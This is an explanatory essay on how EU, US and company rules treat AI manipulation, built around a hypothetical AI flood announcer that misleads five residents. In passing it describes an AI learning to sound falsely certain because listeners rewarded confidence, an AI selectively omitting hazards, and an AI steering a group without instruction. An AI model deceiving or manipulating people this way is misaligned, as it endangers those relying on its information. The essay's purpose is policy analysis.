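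When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people had learned nothing useful about which AI to trust. People who had received four correct answers were still open to persuasion when the AI argued for a false one.

The correct answers came from the researchers after each decision, so this isn't quite a test of a second source. A second opinion that arrives before the decision may also be wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), showing people an alternative to the AI's suggestion didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI. The researchers suspect this was because the alternative was even worse whenever the AI was wrong. Another AI system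 may also share the first one's errors, so calling a fire station or looking out of the window would be better.

The five can get some feedback by checking the bulletin themselves. If they hear on the radio at ten o'clock that the water will reach the fourth stair by eleven, they can mark the stair and look. A clearly wrong forecast would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the bulletin, but a correct one would be weaker evidence about the road, since a system can have a working river gauge and no information about the culvert. To find out about the culvert, they have to ask the neighbour who drove past it.

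## Laws and company thresholds on manipulation

A station that puts an AI announcer on air has legal duties, and the company that built the model may have set its own limits. The most direct law is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes extended it to manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended effects.

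### What the ban covers

An AI system breaks the ban only if it meets three conditions. It must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

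Suppose the five people in the flooded building hear one of these broadcasts:

- **Honest:** The AI announcer says that the water will soon be over their heads and that the north road is dry. Both statements are true.
- **Mistaken:** The announcer says that the road is dry because its map is out of date. The road is flooded.
- **Deliberate:** Someone who wants to loot the building has the announcer say that the road is dry, knowing that it is flooded.

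| Condition | Honest | Mistaken | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Distorted behaviour | No | Probably | Yes |
| Impaired decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Significant harm likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Banned? | No | Depends on the technique | Yes |

These answers rely partly on the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

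The honest warning may frighten people into leaving when they would have stayed, but it also makes them better informed. The European Commission accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason if the information is relevant and accurate. It also expects lawful persuaders to explain the AI system's objectives and how it works, which is hard to do in a short bulletin. Omitting that explanation wouldn't make a true warning illegal, because the other conditions for illegality still wouldn't be met.

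The mistaken warning is the hardest case. The guidelines make an exception for AI systems that incidentally produce false information, particularly if the provider (the company that supplies the system) has explained its limits and built in safeguards. But this assumes the system is neither meant for nor used in sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such as health or elections. Floods aren't among the examples, but the same reasoning applies to them, so the station probably couldn't rely on the exception.

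That doesn't make the mistake illegal, because a regulator would still have to identify a deceptive technique. The Commission's definition includes presenting false information with the "effect" of deceiving people, which could cover an out-of-date map if read literally. But using an old map hardly counts as a technique, and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The case for a violation would be stronger if listeners had preferred confident bulletins during training and the system had therefore learned to sound certain about roads it had no information about.

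In the deliberate version, the regulator could act before anyone drowned, because likely harm is enough. But a lie isn't always illegal under Article 5. If the operator invented a gas leak to get people out of a building that was about to collapse, the broadcast would be deceptive but would probably save them from harm.

Leaving out information can also count as manipulation. Suppose the announcer truthfully says that the road is dry but omits the midnight flood forecast. The Commission's idea of an informed decision includes knowing the risks of each option. It borrows from consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques also include misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. So the ban could cover a calm, selective broadcast even if it used none of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut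 and colleagues counted.

### Enforcement and recent changes

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, including a local council that runs the station. Article 5 still applies when the model is free and open-source.

Another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported, about a year after the ban began, that no authority had announced any enforcement. It gives August 2025 as the date enforcement became possible, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. Both dates have passed, and they probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance.

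The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. If the radio station builds an announcer on another company's model, a national authority would usually supervise the announcer.

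The amendment also delayed the Act's requirements for many "high-risk" systems, including rules on data quality and human oversight, until December 2027. The high-risk list includes AI that prioritises emergency calls or dispatches rescuers, but a flood announcer may fall outside it. In a 2025 public consultation, some respondents asked for the list to include AI that influences emergency decisions such as forced evacuations. The European Commission did not propose this change, but said the AI Office would monitor the area for harm and gaps in the law.

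### The duty to disclose AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain these duties. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rules also cover marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes and some AI-written texts. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Breaking the disclosure rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

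A private phone assistant clearly has to identify itself as an AI, unless that is already obvious. It is less clear whether a one-way broadcast has to, because listeners don't interact with it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely seems authentic, so a clone of the mayor's voice would qualify, but an invented voice reading a bulletin might not.

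The duty to label text may not help either, because the five hear speech. It also doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The station might therefore need only a marking that software can detect, which is no use to people listening on a battery radio.

The Commission expects visible labels to reduce deception, but in experiments labels alone didn't make AI messages less persuasive. The Commission also recognizes that a system that identifies itself as AI can still break Article 5.

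### The Code of Practice

Article 5 applies to what an AI system does to people, while another part of the Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to manage large-scale risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet this duty. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following its safety chapter must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these companies must keep adding safeguards and reassessing until the risk is acceptable.

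The Code mainly addresses models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Five neighbours aren't a large population, but thousands of stations using the same model could reach one. The Code could therefore prompt a company to test how persuasive its model is before release, but it wouldn't require anyone to check whether a particular station had a current map.

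Persuasion experiments could provide evidence for such an assessment. For example, a company might find that its model can change opinions more than skilled humans can, then test whether safeguards reduce the effect. But the company would still have to judge how much persuasion is acceptable, which it can't determine from an average shift on an opinion scale.

### American rules for broadcasts and calls

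The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, but several Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules are relevant to AI warnings. These rules depend mainly on the channel and apply whether or not an AI is involved.

A US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule bans anyone from transmitting the Emergency Alert System's codes or attention signal, or a recording or imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or a few other permitted cases. It protects the sounds people use to recognise an official message. In 2023, the FCC proposed fining Fox $504,000 for using the tones in a comic football promotion. But a false AI-generated bulletin without the tones wouldn't break this rule.

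A station breaks the broadcast hoax rule if it knowingly broadcasts false information about a crime or catastrophe, can foresee substantial public harm, and directly causes such harm. The harm can include injuries, property damage, or drawing emergency workers away from their duties.

The hoax rule would allow both the honest and the mistaken flood broadcasts. The deliberate one would break the rule if people got hurt and the station's licence holder had known the road was flooded. If people ignored the message and stayed safely upstairs, the broadcast wouldn't violate the rule. The rule is therefore narrower than Article 5, under which likely harm can be enough. It also wouldn't apply to a station if hackers had taken over its equipment without its knowledge, though the hackers could face other charges.

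A law on automated phone calls deals more directly with synthetic voices. In February 2024, the FCC confirmed that the law's restrictions on "artificial" voices cover AI-generated ones. Callers generally need the recipient's consent in advance, except in emergencies. A fire service could therefore use an AI voice to warn residents about a flood without first getting their consent.

This ruling followed robocalls in New Hampshire in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in a primary. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for using a misleading caller ID, not for manipulating voters.

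### Company thresholds

AI companies also set their own rules, which may require them to act before releasing a model to the public. They can revise these rules at any time, so the versions described here may be out of date.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. A model that reaches the threshold would need a review of its safety case, the company's argument that the safeguards are good enough, before public release.

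Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached this threshold, based on experiments like those Akbulut and colleagues describe. Stronger evidence that a model had reached it would be large changes in people's behavior across several high-stakes subjects, together with a realistic way for someone to cause severe harm. A higher rate of manipulative cues wouldn't be enough by itself.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. A model counted as "medium" if it was as persuasive as typical human writing, and "high" if it was as persuasive as someone able to change beliefs across a whole country. OpenAI said it would release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place. An AI that beats champion debaters in conversation clearly exceeds the description of medium, but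 it may not meet that of high.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A high score on a persuasion test therefore no longer blocked a release. OpenAI could still ban accounts if it found evidence of a covert influence campaign, but usually only after the people running the campaign had started using the model.

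The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, barred models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. This would apply to an assistant that left out the midnight forecast to get its user to leave. The rule is a standard for model behaviour rather than a measured level of persuasiveness that triggers new safeguards.

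Anthropic took a position between these two. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but set no persuasion threshold for triggering stricter safeguards, because it thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood. However, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant.

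That standard suits emergencies better than a ban on emotional appeals, because it allows a frightening warning if the danger is real. But it applies only to what Claude itself says to people. Separate rules cover what Claude may help a user write. If someone asked it to draft a misleading flood bulletin, the company would have to rely on Claude's judgment about harm and on the company's usage policies.

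Google's threshold and the Code are designed for severe or large-scale risks, so a broadcast that killed five people might be far too small to qualify under either. A company could still fix the fault or ban the operator, but its framework for catastrophic risks would be poorly suited to detecting the problem.

### Process or harm

Akbulut and colleagues argue that European rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and that developers should also examine the process. Before release, a company can observe how a model tries to influence people more reliably than it can predict what will happen to them afterwards. But Article 5 of the EU AI Act already requires a regulator to identify a technique as well as actual or likely harm.

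Supporters of process rules can argue that it is hard to prove a message changed a decision. If the five walk out, nobody can know for certain whether they would have stayed without the broadcast. Experiments can compare many groups, but a court may have to decide whether a message changed the decision of a single group. A rule that requires proof of harm also can't prevent a fatal broadcast, only punish it afterward.

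It is hard to decide what process rules should forbid because even experts disagree about which cues are manipulative. A broad ban on frightening or urgent language could discourage accurate warnings, and it would still allow a calm announcement that left out a hazard such as a flooded culvert.

The AI Act's "reasonably likely" standard is a sensible compromise because it lets regulators act on good evidence of danger before anyone is hurt. For emergency broadcasts, it would help to add process rules, since compliance with them is easier to check than manipulation. A station could be required to record the source of each claim, state when someone last saw the road it is describing, and test what its AI announcer does when the data feed fails. These rules would also help with honest mistakes, which are hard to address through a ban on manipulation.

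### When nobody told the AI to steer

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI steers a group by itself, as the charity facilitators seem to have done. Article 5 wouldn't cover that case, because a small change in donations isn't significant harm and the facilitators used no obvious manipulative technique. But an AI that regularly left minority views out of its summaries could send the neighbours onto a flooded road.

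The European Commission says that a system can break the ban even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone, for example if it learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. If the manipulation is incidental, the ban may not apply if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. The ban therefore depends less on intent than on whether someone could have foreseen and prevented the manipulation.

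The Commission expects each organisation to take the measures it is best placed to take. The developer can test whether the model's summaries tend to leave out minority views. The station knows people will use the system during floods, and it can check the map and arrange for a person to review urgent advice. The station should take more of the blame if it removes the developer's safeguards, and the developer should take more if it knew about the fault and didn't tell the station.

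Survivors may also want compensation, which the AI Act's fines don't provide. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will generally have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Defect and causation could be difficult to prove if the system left out one neighbour's warning and the group then made its own decision.

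The American broadcast hoax rule would help the survivors even less, because the station wouldn't have broken it unless it knew the AI's information was false. They would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the station should have checked the road information or kept the AI off the air.
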